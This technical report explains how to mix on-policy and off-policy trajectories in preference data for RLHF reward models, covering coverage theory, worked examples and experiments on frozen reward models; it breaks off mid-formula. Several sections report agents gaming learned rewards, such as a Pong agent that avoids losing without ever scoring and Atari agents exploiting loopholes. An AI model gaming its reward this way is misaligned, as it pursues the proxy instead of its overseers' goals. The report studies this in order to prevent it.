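# Mixing in-distribution and out-of-distribution trajectories in preference data for reward models

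## What are in-distribution and out-of-distribution trajectories, and why must they be balanced?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes highly rewarded actions more likely. For many tasks, such as walking naturally or writing a good summary, there is no obvious formula for the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better. A reward model learns to predict their answers, and its scores serve as the reward.

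People can review only a small fraction of what a system does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gathered feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. Someone therefore has to choose which behaviour to show people. In-distribution trajectories show what the system does now, while out-of-distribution trajectories show behaviour that it rarely or never produces, in case it matters later. The problem of mixing them is how to divide a limited number of labels between the two.

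A simulated two-legged robot learning to walk has a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions (how hard to turn each joint) in any given state. A trajectory is a record of the resulting states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. For a language model learning to summarise articles, the policy assigns probabilities to responses, and a trajectory is one response to a prompt, here a summary.

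### The loop

With the walking robot, the method of Christiano and colleagues runs as follows.

1. The policy controls the robot and produces trajectories. At the start the policy is random, so the robot mostly falls over.
2. Software cuts segments out of these trajectories and selects pairs. An unlabelled pair is a query. A labeller watches the two clips, each one to two seconds long in the original experiments, and picks the better one, declares a tie or declines to compare them. The pair and its label together make a comparison.
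3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the labels collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, so that trajectories with high scores become more probable.
5. The updated policy produces new trajectories, and the loop begins again.

In practice these steps overlap, and new comparisons keep arriving while the policy trains. Collecting them can take little labour. Contractors spent three to five seconds on the average query, and 900 queries were enough to train a simulated hopping robot to do backflips.

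Language models are trained in much the same loop, but from a better starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example responses. In reward modelling, people compare responses from the fine-tuned model. In policy optimisation, the model is trained against the reward model, usually with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

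How often the loop repeats varies widely. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before training, from online RLHF, which adds new comparisons during training. Commercial developers tend to use online RLHF. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the pipeline in production is "rarely a single pass". *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive generations of a chat model at Meta. After each deployment, the team collected new conversations and labels, then retrained the reward models before updating the chat model.

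### From comparisons to scores

The robot's reward model assigns a number to every step. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of these numbers over a segment $\sigma$. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparison, converts two such sums into the probability that a labeller prefers the first segment:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}}$$

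Suppose the robot takes steady steps in one clip and staggers in the other, and the reward model gives the clips total rewards of 2 and 1, respectively. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the steady clip is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 0.73. Equal totals would give 0.5, and a lead of 3 for the steady clip would give 0.95.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the labels people actually gave become as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

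$$L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in D} \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons. If the labeller preferred the first segment, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0; if the second, the other way round; for a tie, both are one half. In the example the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, when the labeller prefers the steady clip, and about 1.31 when the labeller prefers the stagger. A label that contradicts the prediction moves the parameters more. For language models a single score for the whole response replaces the sum over steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, and the rest of the calculation is identical.

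Only the comparisons in $D$ enter the loss, so behaviour that makes up most of $D$ dominates the fit, and behaviour missing from $D$ has no term in the loss. The reward model still outputs a score for the missing behaviour, as it does for any input, but that score is extrapolated.

The formula also depends only on the difference between the two sums, so adding 100 to both leaves the probability at 0.73. If labellers compare shuffling gaits only with other shuffles, and long strides only with other strides, the labels don't determine whether a stride should score higher than a shuffle. The ranking then depends on how the network happens to generalise. Mixed data therefore needs to include some comparisons of strides with shuffles.

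### Two distributions

A distribution, in this setting, describes which trajectories turn up and how often. Two distributions matter here, and it is easy to confuse them.

An in-distribution trajectory is one that the current policy produces with appreciable probability, and an out-of-distribution trajectory is one that it would rarely or never produce. "On-policy" is a narrower term for trajectories sampled from the current policy itself, though Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use it more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution is a matter of degree because language models give every possible response a probability above zero, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

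The other distribution is the set of trajectories in the reward model's labelled comparisons. Machine-learning researchers often call an input "out-of-distribution" when it differs from a model's training data. The term can be confusing here because a trajectory can be ordinary for the policy but entirely new to the reward model. This report uses "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" to refer to the policy. For the reward model, it uses "coverage" to mean how much of the behaviour that a policy may produce is present in the labelled data.

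Whenever the policy changes, it produces trajectories unlike those the reward model was trained on. Suppose a robot has learned to shuffle forward without falling, and labellers have compared several hundred of its shuffles. The reward model learns to rank shuffles well. If an update then makes the robot take long strides, those strides are out of distribution because the labellers compared only shuffles.

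| Behaviour, just after the update | Does the current policy produce it? | Does the reward model have labels on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long strides | Often | No |
| Shuffles | Rarely | Yes, many |
| Cartwheels | Never | No |

Strides are now in-distribution, but the reward model has no labels on them. The comparisons of shuffles were in-distribution when the labellers made them, but they are now stale because the policy has changed. If the labellers always preferred faster shuffles, the reward model may have learned something like "forward speed of the torso is good", which was roughly true for shuffles. It would then give a high score to a headlong dive.

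The same thing happens to the summariser. Its reward model is first trained on comparisons of summaries from the fine-tuned model, which are the kind of summaries the policy produces when reinforcement learning begins. According to Ackermann and colleagues, this match typically holds only for the first training step. Every later update moves the policy's responses further from the labelled ones. This is likely to lead to overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. The KL penalty slows the drift but also limits how much the policy can improve.

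### Where out-of-distribution trajectories come from

"Out-of-distribution" covers several quite different kinds of data, and evidence about one kind does not automatically carry over to another.

Much out-of-distribution data comes from earlier versions of the policy. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store old trajectories in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, which saves simulation time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a generic version of the training loop in which the queries also come from this buffer. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model replaces the human labeller, and the system keeps sampling comparison pairs from the buffer as it fills. Out-of-distribution data accumulates unintentionally in these cases because the buffer is long and the policy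 changes, so the data mostly shows behaviour the policy has abandoned. In the robot example, labellers are still comparing falls and shuffles when the policy already produces strides.

A second kind of trajectory comes from other models and from people. Lambert describes popular public datasets that pool responses from many models. A developer who uses one to train a summariser's reward model gets summaries in many styles, some of them better than anything the current policy can write. Nie and colleagues sampled some of the alternative responses for their comparisons from a fixed pool of policy models, and produced others by prompting a model to rewrite responses. The robot's equivalent would be recordings of a different controller, or of a person steering the robot by hand. This data can include behaviour that the policy may reach after more training, as well as behaviour that it will never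 reach.

People deliberately search for or synthesise the remaining kind, choosing trajectories that are novel or that the reward model is uncertain about. The method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) synthesises hypothetical trajectories and asks people to label them, on the grounds that trajectories from the training environment alone lack diversity and rarely include unsafe states. For example, a labeller could label a fall down a staircase as bad before the robot has encountered one. The search needs an acquisition function, which ranks possible queries by how useful their labels are likely to be. Novelty alone is a poor criterion because nobody will ever need to judge most of the trajectories that a robot has never produced.

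A finding that queries from a replay buffer waste labels therefore applies only to old behaviour. It doesn't settle whether a few synthesised falls would be worth adding.

### The tradeoff

Suppose labellers can make 1,000 comparisons, and let $w$ be the fraction made on out-of-distribution trajectories. At $w = 0.2$, they make 200 comparisons on behaviour outside the current policy's range and 800 on behaviour inside it. Raising $w$ leaves fewer comparisons for behaviour inside that range, which the next update depends on.

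When $w$ is too high, the reward model has to cover more behaviour than its labels can pin down. Labels that compare crawling with cartwheels cannot also teach it to tell a slight limp from a clean step, which is the distinction a nearly competent walker needs. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct case for a low $w$, arguing that it is better to learn the reward precisely where the current policy operates than "inadequately" over every possible state and action. Its example is a robot, Bob, whose current task is picking up blocks. Bob's overseer is shown a query about something else and answers that Bob should not harm people, which uses up a label without improving Bob's grasping.

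The example also shows the risk of having no out-of-distribution labels. A label about not harming people is useless for Bob's current grasping, but the overseer would surely want the reward model to have it before Bob's policy changes enough to make harm likely. With $w = 0$, the label arrives only after the policy has begun to produce the harmful behaviour. A reward model with no labels beyond the current policy's range has no reliable basis for its rewards outside that range, and training pushes the policy to leave it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their queries at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any.

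One apparent solution is to label only trajectories from the current policy, and to label new ones after every update. Christiano and colleagues came close to this. They collected labels throughout training, at a decreasing rate, to balance having an accurate reward model at the start against adapting it as the agent met new states. In a simulator, with labels arriving continuously, the policy never gets far from the trajectories most recently compared.

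Developers of language models can seldom do this. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly batches, with specialist work in fields such as mathematics booked weeks ahead. A policy can change a lot in that time. He reports that practitioners assume the best comparisons come from the model being trained or its close relatives, though he says the need for such data is "not well documented". The potential gain from out-of-distribution labels therefore depends on how far the policy moves before the next labels arrive and whether anyone can predict the direction.

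## Why does the mix change the reward model's errors?

A reward model's average error depends on the set of trajectories it is measured on. The relevant sets here are the labelled data, the trajectories the policy produces now, and those it will produce after the next update. Two inequalities relate the average errors on these sets, and the out-of-distribution share $w$ affects both.

### From the labelled data to the policy

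Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the current policy produces trajectory $\tau$, and let $q(\tau)$ be the same probability for the out-of-distribution source, such as another model. When a fraction $w$ of the labelled trajectories comes from $q$, the labelled data as a whole follows the mixture

$$m(\tau) = (1-w)\,p(\tau) + w\,q(\tau)$$

The error on a trajectory is the absolute gap between the reward model's score $\hat r$ and the true reward $r$. Let $e$ be the average error over the mixture, and let $e_p$ and $e_q$ be the averages over its two parts. Errors can't be negative, so

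$$e = (1-w)\,e_p + w\,e_q \;\ge\; (1-w)\,e_p \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad e_p \le \frac{e}{1-w}$$

At $w = 0.2$, the error on the current policy is at most $1.25e$. At $w = 0.75$ it could be as high as $4e$, because all of the error might lie in the quarter of the data that the policy produces.

Now suppose an update changes the policy's distribution from $p$ to $p'$. Multiplying and dividing by $m$ gives

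$$e_{p'} = \sum_\tau m(\tau)\,\frac{p'(\tau)}{m(\tau)}\,|\hat r(\tau) - r(\tau)| \;\le\; e \cdot \max_\tau \frac{p'(\tau)}{m(\tau)}$$

If a particular stride makes up 2% of the labelled data and 40% of the updated robot's behaviour, its ratio is 20, and the error on the new policy could be 20 times the error on the labelled data. If the labelled data doesn't contain that stride, the ratio is infinite and the inequality puts no limit on the error.

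Out-of-distribution labels keep the ratio $p'/m$ finite wherever $q$ includes the new behaviour. Since $m$ is never less than $wq$, the ratio is at most $1/w$ times the largest value of $p'/q$. In the ideal case, $q$ matches the next policy's distribution exactly, so $q = p'$ and the error after the update is at most $e/w$.

With perfect prediction and $w = 0.5$, the limit is therefore $2e$ both before and after the update. An even split may still be a poor default, because $e$ tends to rise when a fixed number of labels has to cover more varied behaviour. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a lemma that relates error to the number of labels. With high probability, the mean squared error in the differences between scores is at most proportional to $\log|\mathcal R|/N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions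 the model could represent. The bound on the typical error therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so four times as many labels halve it.

### An example with 100 kinds of behaviour

This invented example only illustrates the arithmetic. There are 100 kinds of behaviour, and the current policy uses 4 of them equally often. Labellers can provide 400 labels. The error in a kind with $n$ labels is $1/\sqrt n$, capped at 1, so a kind without labels has an error of 1. An update then moves half of the policy's behaviour evenly into 12 nearby kinds and leaves the rest in the original 4.

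| Where the 400 labels go | Error on the labelled data ($e$) | Error on the current policy | Error after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the 4 current kinds | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 300 on the 4, 100 over the other 96 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 300 on the 4, 100 on the 12 nearby kinds | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 100 on the 4, 300 over the other 96 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 200 on the 4, then 200 sampled from the updated policy | 0.14, then 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

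When all the labels go to the current kinds, each kind has 100 labels and an error of 0.10. After the update, half of the behaviour still has that error and the other half has an error of 1, so the average error is 0.55.

Moving 100 labels to the 12 nearby kinds leaves the current kinds with 75 labels each instead of 100, which raises their error only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The nearby kinds go from no labels to about eight each, and their error falls from 1 to 0.35. After the update, the error is less than half what it would have been without this change.

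Spreading the same 100 labels over all 96 other kinds barely reduces the error after the update, because each kind gets only about one label. The share $w$ is 0.25 in both cases, so it doesn't determine the result on its own. Spreading 300 labels over the 96 kinds lowers the error after the update to 0.38, but that is still worse than putting 100 labels on the right 12, and it doubles the error on the current policy.

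If the labellers hold back 200 labels until the policy has been updated, they don't need to predict its new behaviour. Half of the updated policy's behaviour is still in the original kinds, so sampling from it puts 100 of the held-back labels there and 100 on the new kinds. This gives the same final allocation as a correct prediction. If the labellers instead used all 200 on the 12 new kinds, the error would fall to 0.19. The drawback of waiting is that the error on the updated policy is 0.57 until the new labels arrive, and the update itself relies on a reward model trained without labels from the 12 new kinds.

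The best share also depends on how much the errors before and after the policy update each matter. If the 12 kinds are known in advance, the average of the two errors is lowest at $w \approx 0.41$, where the error is 0.13 before the update and 0.20 after it. If only the updated policy matters, the best share is $w \approx 0.59$, and if only the current policy matters, it is zero.

A prediction doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth acting on here. If the 100 labels go to 12 kinds that the policy never uses, the errors in the two stages are 0.12 and 0.56, only slightly worse than the 0.10 and 0.55 from ignoring the future. With equal weight on the two stages, acting on it lowers the expected error if the prediction has more than about a 7% chance of being right. The threshold is low because the current kinds already have plenty of labels. With 40 labels in total instead of 400, giving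 up a quarter of them would increase the error on the current kinds more.

The result depends on several assumptions. One is that labels on one kind of trajectory teach the reward model nothing about another, which is too pessimistic for a neural network. Another is that the first label is worthless, since $1/\sqrt 1 = 1$, although a single label might be enough to establish that falling down a staircase is bad. A third is that every error counts equally, whatever harm it causes.

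The example is too optimistic because its update moves the policy without regard to the reward model's mistakes, whereas real training moves the policy towards high scores, including those that are high by mistake. A construction from a proof by Song and colleagues shows how an average can hide such a mistake. A response has probability $1/n^4$, the reward model overrates it by $n$, and every other score is correct. The mean squared error is then $n^2/n^4 = 1/n^2$. For $n = 10$, a response that appears once in 10,000 samples is overrated by 10 points, yet the mean squared error is only 0.01. A policy that maximises the score will favour that response.

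### From reward error to value error

A robot collects rewards over many steps, so small errors can accumulate. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state, which is the total reward expected from that point on under the policy. Later rewards count for less because a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

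In an appendix, Hu and colleagues bound the error in these values. Suppose the average reward error per step is at most $\varepsilon$ on the states and actions that the current policy visits. Suppose also that the algorithm's estimated values differ from the exact values under the learned reward by at most $\alpha$ on average, again on the policy's own states and actions. Then

$$\text{average value error} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

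The proof bounds the reward error and the value-estimation error separately. The estimation error contributes at most $\alpha$. The reward error contributes at most $\varepsilon$ at the current step, $\gamma\varepsilon$ at the next, $\gamma^2\varepsilon$ at the one after, and so on, for a total of at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the paper's experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can become a value error of 1.

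Adding up the steps this way requires the distribution of states and actions to stay the same at every step. That is roughly true of a robot in a steady walk, but not of one that starts upright and falls over. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an aid to intuition and don't claim it is tight.

The bound supports a low $w$ because it includes only errors on the current policy's behaviour, which the mixture inequality limits to $e/(1-w)$. Out-of-distribution labels can reduce the bound only if what the reward model learns from them carries over to that behaviour.

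But training also has to improve the policy, which requires comparing the actions the policy usually takes with actions it rarely takes. Those rare actions carry almost no weight in an average over current behaviour, so $\varepsilon$ can be small even when the error is large on the action that the policy adopts in the next update.

### Which trajectories to pair

Each comparison gives information only about the difference between two trajectories' scores, although the calculations so far have treated each label as a measurement of one trajectory's reward. A reward model can therefore learn different things from two datasets that contain the same trajectories but pair them differently.

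If labellers never compare a shuffle with a stride, as in the earlier example, their labels don't determine the reward offset between the two groups, and more comparisons within each group won't change that. But an update that chooses between shuffling and striding depends on this offset.

Statisticians describe the condition with a graph in which each item is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, the scores are identifiable if the lines connect all the points and one constraint fixes the arbitrary constant. Estimating the scores from actual labels requires more. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for maximum-likelihood estimates, strong connection, which means that every item can be reached from every other by following comparisons from winner to loser. If strides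 win every comparison with shuffles, the fit keeps improving as the offset grows, so the offset has no finite estimate.

How many pairs need to cross between the groups depends on how evenly matched the groups are. If the scores within each group are already known, the standard error of the estimated offset is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)}}$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the stride wins crossing pair $i$. With 25 crossing pairs in which the stride leads by 1 point, $P_i$ is 0.73 and the standard error is about 0.45. With a lead of 3 points, $P_i$ is 0.95 and the standard error is about 0.94. Labellers find a good stride against a terrible shuffle easy to judge, but their answers reveal little about the size of the gap.

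A reward error of 0.45 can change the policy a great deal. Under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy for a reward model $\hat r$ multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating one group of responses by 0.45 multiplies the odds of choosing that group over the other by $e^{4.5}$, or about 90.

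Random pairing often solves the problem. If each member of a pair independently has a 25% chance of being out of distribution, then $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75$, or 37.5%, of the pairs cross, meaning they contain one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution trajectory. Merging finished datasets does not create such pairs. If a developer adds a public set of comparisons between other models' responses to a set of comparisons between the policy's own responses, no pair in the mixture crosses, however large the two sets are.

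A reward model can sometimes work out the offset without pairs that cross groups, because it scores features that the groups share. If it scores a gait by speed and smoothness, it can learn how much each is worth from comparisons of shuffles, then apply the same weights to strides. But it can't learn the weight of a feature that never varies within a group, such as whether both feet leave the ground, from within-group comparisons. If every stride has the feature and no shuffle does, it cancels out of each comparison. *ResponseRank* applies the point to language models, noting that a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code, provides no basis for comparing scores across the two.

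With language models, another kind of offset is harmless for training. Labellers normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the reward model learns scores only up to a constant for each prompt, as Song and colleagues note. The policy never chooses between responses to different prompts, so these constants don't affect which response it should give. Training therefore needs crossing pairs that compare one of the policy's own responses with an out-of-distribution response to the same prompt.

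*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) nonetheless gives a theoretical argument for comparing responses across prompts. Two responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable in expectation. However, the standard-error formula implies that very unequal pairs carry less information about the size of the difference.

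### Coverage theory

The largest ratio $p'/m$ measures how well the labelled data covers the next policy. Several formal guarantees depend on ratios of this kind and differ mainly in which policies the data must cover.

Song and colleagues study a fixed set of comparisons between responses sampled from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model at the start of training. Global coverage requires a finite constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

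$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy $\pi$, every prompt $x$ and every response $y$. This is a very strong requirement. One possible policy always gives the response that the reference policy finds least likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 53 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible responses, so the least likely has a probability of at most $10^{-249}$ and $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least $10^{249}$.

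Partial coverage applies the same condition only to policies near the reference. "Near" refers to the KL divergence, the average logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the responses that $\pi$ itself produces. Song and colleagues prove that partial coverage is enough for the standard method, in which a policy trains against a separate reward model under a KL penalty. They assume that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy's KL divergence is then at most $2R'/\beta$, and its shortfall from the best achievable result is at most proportional to

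$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is the mean squared reward error on the reference policy's responses and $C$ is the largest ratio among policies within that KL limit. The result counts both the true reward and the KL penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has no such guarantee without global coverage. The proof uses three possible responses, only two of which the reference policy produces. DPO can fit the labels on those two almost perfectly while making both slightly less likely than they should be. The leftover probability goes to the third, unlabelled response. The reference policy gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. The standard method avoids this by measuring the divergence on the policy's own samples, where the unlabelled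 response would show up.

A policy can stay within a KL limit and still often produce responses that are almost absent from the preference data. Song and colleagues point out that under a limit of $k$, the new policy's probability for a response can be as much as $e^{k/\pi(y\mid x)}$ times the reference policy's. If $k = 1$ and the new policy gives a response 10% of the time, this ratio can be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the reference policy may produce that response only 4 or 5 times in a million. A dataset of a few thousand comparisons would almost certainly not contain it. The theorem allows a KL divergence of up to 40, rather than 1, if scores lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05.

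These ratios treat responses as unrelated, but a model can generalise from one response to another. Song and colleagues show the effect in a synthetic experiment. They gave each of 100 responses a vector of 16 features and made the true reward a weighted sum of the features. They then generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, excluding the best response. Both DPO and training against a reward model still raised the probability of the best response, because the labelled responses varied along all 16 features. They repeated the DPO experiment with 500 unrelated responses, half of them unlabelled. The average probability of the unlabelled responses rose even though their rewards could be arbitrarily bad.

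Covering features can therefore substitute for covering individual trajectories. A few well-chosen out-of-distribution labels might be enough if the labeled trajectories vary in the features that the next policy will change. But we can't use the theorem to identify those features in advance for a neural network, because the network learns its own features.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low expected error on the data distribution guarantees low regret, meaning that the policy loses little true reward compared with the best possible one. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error still leads to a policy with high regret. Similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.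 These results are compatible with the guarantee because how low the error must be depends on the data distribution. If a harmful action makes up one thousandth of the data, misjudging it by one point adds only 0.001 to the reward model's average error. A test score without a description of the test data is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise.

A more recent analysis allows for mixed data explicitly. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, let the labelled responses come from a mixture of policies. Their bound on the total error has separate terms for the finite number of prompts and responses, for an approximation in the KL penalty, and for what they call reward shift, the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the current policy. The reward-shift term is at most

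$$\sqrt{\sum_\tau \frac{p'(\tau)^2}{m(\tau)}} \;\times\; \sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}$$

in the notation used above, where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the mean squared reward error on the labelled mixture. The first factor averages the ratio $p'/m$ over the new policy's behaviour instead of taking its largest value, so one rare trajectory with an extreme ratio has less influence.

The bound ranks the allocations in the 100-kinds example correctly. With 100 labels on the 12 nearby kinds, the coverage factor is 1.15 and the bound is 0.23, which happens to equal the true error after the update. With 300 labels spread over the other 96 kinds, the bound is 0.96 and the true error is 0.38. With 100 labels spread over the 96, the bound is 1.44, which is uninformative because no error in the example exceeds 1. With no labels outside the current policy, the bound is infinite.

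Tang and colleagues also split the coverage factor into a part for prompts and a part for responses. A summariser's reward model may be trained on the right mix of summaries, but only of news articles. If users then submit legal contracts, the mismatch is in the prompts, and more varied summaries of news won't remove it.

In their bound, more labels on relevant behaviour reduce $L_{\text{train}}$, and labels on behaviour closer to the policy's own reduce the coverage factor. Tang and colleagues derive rules for dividing computation between prompts and responses, but say their analysis yields no explicit rule for allocating preference labels. Such a rule would need to account for how quickly errors fall with labels on each kind of behaviour and how the policy's behaviour will change. The 100-kinds example assumes both. In practice, $L_{\text{train}}$ is hard even to measure, because pairwise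 labels don't reveal the true rewards.

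## What happens when all the data comes from the current policy and the policy then changes?

In the robot example, the labellers have compared only shuffles, so $w = 0$. A policy update raises the probability of whatever the reward model scores highest, including strides the robot has tried only once or twice. The scores for those strides are extrapolated from shuffles, and some are wrong. No label has corrected them, so the next update relies on them too.

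Training finds the reward model's mistakes more reliably than chance would. Suppose there are ten kinds of shuffle and ten kinds of stride, all equally good. The reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for shuffles, which have labels, and 1 for strides, which don't. On average, the top-scoring shuffle's score is too high by 0.15 and the top-scoring stride's by 1.54. A stride scores highest overall more than 99% of the time, even though strides are no better than shuffles. With 100 kinds of stride, the average error for the top-scoring one rises to about 2.5. In a real network, errors on similar strides are usually correlated, so the effective number of candidates is smaller, but the policy still drifts towards the behaviour with the least reliable scores.

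### Experiments with frozen reward models

Christiano and colleagues tested this in a 2017 ablation by gathering every query at the start of training instead of throughout. They used 700 labels per run for the simulated robots and 5,500 for the Atari games. A program supplied the labels and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so human error can't explain the outcome.

The agents performed poorly because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part produced bizarre behaviour. One Pong agent avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to be interleaved with training.

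The ablation is a harsh test because the policy starts out random, so most of the labels covered incompetent behaviour. A language model is much more competent when it begins reinforcement learning, so the effect may differ in size. The full method collected labels at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps already taken, so each doubling of training time got about the same number of labels. The human contractors couldn't keep to this schedule exactly. Christiano and colleagues attribute one robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from it, and they suggest that in some Atari runs uneven labelling may have concentrated the labels on narrow parts of the game.

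A reward model can also fail after receiving labels throughout training. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward without improving the game score.

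The frozen reward models were trained on labels for states that the original agents visited in the game. A new agent starts from different random behaviour and can reach states that the labellers never judged. When the reward model keeps learning, labellers can mark a loophole as bad once the agent starts using it often.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage grows with distance, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring this with human labels would be expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

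$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy reward model. The score rises at first, peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and then falls, even though the proxy's own score is still rising.

With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the gold score peaks at 7.4 when $d = 7.4$. It falls to 6.2 at $d = 12$, and at $d = 20$ the policy is no better than when it started. In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far but didn't raise the gold score at a given distance.

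A gold reward model is itself a neural network, so it may make some of the same errors as the proxies. Its scores are also free of the inconsistency and fatigue that affect human judgments. The curve is therefore better evidence for the shape of the decline than for where the decline would begin with human judges.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a frozen reward model with an updated one. The policy is a language model that compares two responses and writes a critique justifying its choice, and the reward model scores the critiques. Both reward models began with about the same accuracy, but the frozen one gradually got worse during training while the updated one stayed accurate. Policies trained with the updated reward model also did better across the benchmarks.

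Wang and colleagues could update the scorer without new human work because they had stored human critiques of the same response pairs. Another language model measured how closely each new critique matched the human one, and this similarity became the training target. Few tasks allow this, because a stored preference between two summaries doesn't determine how a third would compare with them, whereas a stored human critique can serve as a reference for many later critiques.

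### Collecting new comparisons

The standard remedy is to collect new comparisons after each update. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected over a million comparisons in weekly batches. As the chat model improved, Meta used its latest versions to generate responses for labelling.

Meta's reward models generally became more accurate on its helpfulness test set as the weekly batches accumulated. This trend doesn't show how much recency matters, because each batch also added to the total number of labels. A cleaner test would hold the number of labels fixed and vary only the age of the comparisons.

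Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) came closer to that test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At Anthropic, they updated reward models and policies roughly every week with fresh human comparisons. To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, they trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used only comparisons from the initial phase of collection, while the other used an even mixture of initial comparisons, comparisons from a stronger intermediate system, and comparisons from the weekly online phase. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This result favours including fresh data, but the mixture was also more varied, so the test can't separate the effect of recency from that of variety.

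Bai and colleagues expected an improvement because their reward models were less well calibrated at high scores, meaning that the predicted preference probabilities matched the labellers' choices less closely. Better policies tend to produce high-scoring responses, so comparing those responses adds labels where calibration is weakest.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what repeated collection could achieve. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score is

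$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

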